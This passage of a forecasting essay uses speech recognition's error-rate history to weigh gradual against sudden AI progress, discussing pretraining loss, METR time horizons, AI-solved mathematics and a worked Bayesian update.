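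Microsoft's 2011 experiments provide a check on Yudkowsky's point about precursors. The deep network improved on the Gaussian mixtures by 7.5 points. A network with one hidden layer, neighboring frames and triphone outputs used nearly all the same technology but improved on them by only 1.2 points, or 16% as much. Its share of the gain was much smaller than its share of the technology, as Yudkowsky would expect, but larger than his figure of 10%.

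Christiano's answer about evolution implies that abilities nobody is trying to improve can change quickly. Whisper may be an example in speech recognition. It only tied with a LibriSpeech-trained network on LibriSpeech's clean test but made less than half as many errors on unfamiliar speech. A forecaster who followed only LibriSpeech would have seen no progress. But the comparison exaggerates the change, because other companies already had general recognizers that did better than a LibriSpeech-trained network on unfamiliar speech.

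### What a forecaster could have seen in 2008

Most of what the 2011 result required was public by 2008, including Hinton's method for training deep networks and more than enough transcribed phone calls.

Forecasters lacked evidence that a network could handle thousands of triphone outputs, and the Bing experiment that supplied it was more than a year away. A well-informed forecaster could have named neural networks as one candidate for a better acoustic model, but would have had no good basis for predicting that such a model would arrive in 2011 rather than 2020.

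The same forecaster could still have predicted the error rate well. Extending the 2000–2004 trend gave 7.0% for 2017, or 8.9% assuming no improvement between 2004 and 2008. IBM's actual result in 2017 on the 2004 recordings was 7.7%.

So the trend was a good guide to later error rates but not to the method that would achieve them, which supports Christiano on the forecast and Yudkowsky on the explanation. Extending the trend in 2008 would still have been a bold forecast, because existing methods were visibly yielding less each year. The forecaster would have been betting that somebody would find a replacement, without knowing who or how.

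### Why the curve was fairly smooth

Five conditions shaped the speech curve, and they did not all push in the same direction.

Researchers had neglected neural networks as a rival method, which made the change more abrupt. Few people trained full neural recognizers during the years when computers got faster and collections of recordings got larger, so the networks of 2011 benefited all at once from more than a decade of improvements in computing and data. If laboratories had kept testing neural networks on telephone calls, the networks would probably have caught up earlier and in smaller steps. Such neglect is less likely in AI today because so much money is spent on the search for better methods, but a whole field can still share a mistaken belief, as speech researchers did about triphone outputs.

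Cheaper computing made the 2011 experiment possible, but computing power was still scarce. One training run took about a month, so Microsoft could not immediately train on 2,000 hours of speech or try dozens of designs. That scarcity spread the gains over six years. A laboratory that finds a better method when it already has plenty of spare computing power could make similar gains in months.

Speech recognition's error rates fell more steeply because the Fisher calls were already stored when neural networks became able to use them. Language models have depended on data even more, according to an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of each year's public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient in its use of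 computing, or about 1.5-fold a year, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, or about 1.2-fold a year. Progress from data should be fairly smooth if each year's data is only somewhat better than the last. However, the experiment used very little computing by current standards and covered only the first stage of training.

The fourth condition was an existing system with a place for the new part. This let deep networks compete early, but their first effect on the record was small because the refinements in the best systems already corrected many of the same errors. Without such a system, engineers have to rebuild everything around a new method before it can compete, and its gains may then arrive together. End-to-end networks are a partial test of this, since they replaced almost the whole recognizer. Google's 2019 network had an error rate of 5.8% on LibriSpeech's harder test set,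 compared with 7.5% for the best earlier hybrid. That improvement equals about four years of progress at the 2000–2004 pace, not ten, and is roughly the same as the gain from IBM's 2015 record on Switchboard.

Finally, many groups shared one test. IBM, Microsoft and others published each improvement within months, so every record was only a little better than the one before. If one laboratory had done all this work in secret, starting from a 16.1% error rate in 2011, and announced 5.1% in 2017, the same research would have looked like a single advance 13 years ahead of the trend. Removing the shared test would therefore enlarge a jump more than removing any other condition, at least as outsiders see it. AI companies still report scores on common benchmarks, but they also keep models private. Christiano has said the main reason new methods now seem to appear suddenly is that large private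 projects go unannounced for a while.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The first stage of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score this. For each token in a text the model has not seen, take the probability p that it gave to the correct token, and average the negative logarithms:

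log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p

Pretraining loss, for which lower values are better, is the logarithm of perplexity, a measure that IBM's speech researchers used in the 1970s.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released log-perplexity scores for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a part of its own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that this measure is the key to understanding progress in AI. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At 0.91, the next token is about as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely ones.

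METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, analyzed the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the released models' losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This looks like a change in the rate of progress. At the new pace, the loss fell by about 0.117 in the nine months to November, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old pace. That put OpenAI about 4.6 years ahead of its earlier trend, but the lead came from several models, none of which made a ten-year jump by itself. If the new pace continued, the lead would pass ten years in the autumn of 2027, through gains accumulated across models, as on Switchboard.

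Nine months is a short time, and the fast pace may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an explanation that would fit a temporary burst. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and one of its leaders described the model of early 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated and then used computing power it already had. That resembles speech recognition after 2011, when much of the apparent acceleration was recovery from slow years. If AI systems are instead speeding up the research, the pace could hold or increase.

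The measurement is also open to question. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve reflects an artifact, and that OpenAI acknowledges the test data is small. The post expresses doubt that this explains the acceleration.

A second parallel with speech concerns the flat years. According to the blog, GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. Yet the models improved a great deal in that time through later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which OpenAI had trained further to reason step by step. Their losses were about equal, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds Anthropic's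 own loss curve and also stresses that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress the loss measure misses in models that anyone can download. Among models with equal loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models overall. Reading the flat loss curve as a plateau in AI would have repeated Fortner's mistake with the NIST chart, which was to treat one line as the whole field.

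### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and most of the tasks involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling about every 3.6 months.

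*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gave the earlier estimate as a doubling every seven months and predicted that the pace would slow again. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and 10-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. The rate clearly changed, but in stages. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might bring a sudden leap, but the runs took place and progress "didn't involve any very large jumps".

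Part of the pattern may come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could explain some of the speedup as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range, but not the fast pace since March 2025, when the horizon was already an hour.

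Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming problems, followed a single linear trend throughout. Epoch AI suggests that the trend did not change because developers had not aimed their recent training at problems of that kind, where a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools.

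The record can also speed up because a different laboratory takes the lead. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist looks at each company separately on Epoch AI's combined capability index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, perhaps for the same reason, and then overtook the other. Someone who looks only at the best score at each date may see two accelerations and expect a third. Progress in speech recognition also sped up when a faster-improving method overtook one that was improving more slowly.

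### Research mathematics

The advance in mathematics felt much more sudden. For decades no AI system had solved a famous open problem unaided, and then in 2026 AI systems solved several in quick succession. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

This is best explained as a threshold effect that arrived early because of a change of rate. A proof fails if any essential step is wrong, so the formula for whole sentences applies here as well. Take a proof of 100 steps in which errors are independent:

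| Chance of an error at each step | Chance that the whole proof is right |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 82% |

The real numbers are different because a model can retry and check its own work. Retries move the threshold to a higher error rate, but the curve is still nonlinear.

The loss figures suggest that the faster decline made the abilities arrive sooner. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the 2022–2025 pace and about one year at the 2026 pace. With a slower decline, the same abilities would probably have arrived around the end of the decade, and they might still have seemed to appear without warning.

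This does not count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' rules. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes measures that go from zero to a positive number, because the first step is always infinitely large, and argues that if such a step matters, some broader and older measure should jump too. In mathematics, one such measure is the number of major problems that people and machines together solve each year. That number very probably jumped in 2026, so the rule removes less of the surprise here than it does for most inventions.

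Mathematics is the strongest of these comparisons for Yudkowsky's side. Even a forecaster who had known the future loss curve exactly could not have predicted what a model at a loss of 0.76 could do. When the figures came out, Yudkowsky said, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki now expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not specify which ones. Getting there from 0.76 would take five or six months at the 2026 pace or about three years at the old one.

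### How far one case can be stretched

Speech recognition is a single field, and it attracts attention because its error rates seemed to stall and then fall sharply. Anyone can find a case to support either gradual or sudden progress. Astral Codex Ten calls this "reference class tennis", in which one person cites the Industrial Revolution and the other responds with the atomic bomb.

Choosing speech recognition as the case introduces two opposing biases. Its progress looks abrupt, so it should be more likely than most cases to contain a real jump. Finding none is therefore somewhat better evidence for gradual progress than finding none in a case that already looked smooth. But forecasters can study speech closely only because DARPA paid many laboratories to take the same tests for years, and shared tests make progress look smoother. Progress may be smoother in fields with good records than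 in fields without them.

The pace of research is a more serious difference. People designed every speech recognizer between 1969 and 2017. Old recognizers labeled the training data for new ones, but they didn't design them. AI models now write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive.

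OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect. Its researchers' use of AI rose about tenfold after July 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher stayed almost level (Grendel1209, 2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*). Christiano responds to the general worry by arguing that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, so the feedback should build up visibly. The speech recognition record provides no evidence for or against this.

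Word error rate is also a narrow measure, and so are its successors. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with results from work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. Test scores may therefore improve smoothly while progress in ordinary work is slower, or comes suddenly when models become reliable enough to use without supervision.

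### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that some important AI capability will make a jump of more than ten years in a single advance during the next decade. Call this event D, and suppose the forecaster starts at 20%. The new evidence is that speech recognition replaced its central method without such a jump. Bayes' rule gives

P(D | speech) = P(D) × P(speech | D) / [P(D) × P(speech | D) + P(not D) × P(speech | not D)]

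The two likelihoods are illustrative. About a third of the trends that AI Impacts examined had a large jump, and those were trends that people already suspected. So if D is false, a suspicious-looking case such as speech might turn out to be smooth 70% of the time. If D is true, AI may be a field in which jumps are more common, and the chance of a smooth result might be 55%. Then

P(D | speech) = 0.20 × 0.55 / (0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.11 / 0.67 = 16%

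The forecaster should move from 20% to 16%. Other starting points and likelihoods give these results, with P(speech | not D) fixed at 70%:

| Starting probability | Speech barely relevant (65% if D) | Middle case (55% if D) | Speech highly relevant (35% if D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| 20% | 19% | 16% | 11% |
| 50% | 48% | 44% | 33% |

Someone who thinks that AI's role in research has changed everything should use the first column of results. Using the last column requires believing that AI capabilities generally either all jump or all don't, which is hard to defend when Go and chess behaved so differently. A forecaster whose starting probability already included the evidence from speech recognition should not update on it again.

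The case is even weaker evidence about changes in the rate of progress, although progress in speech recognition did speed up. Suppose the forecaster gives a 40% chance that progress on some capability will at least double its pace for several years. If speech were a random example, its speedup might be 60% likely if this is going to happen and 40% likely if it is not, which would raise the estimate to 50%. But people study speech because its error rate fell so fast after the slow years, so the example they study would probably include a speedup either way. With likelihoods of 95% and 90%, the estimate rises only to 41%. The forecaster does not need the analogy for time horizons, because METR has already measured a doubling of the pace.
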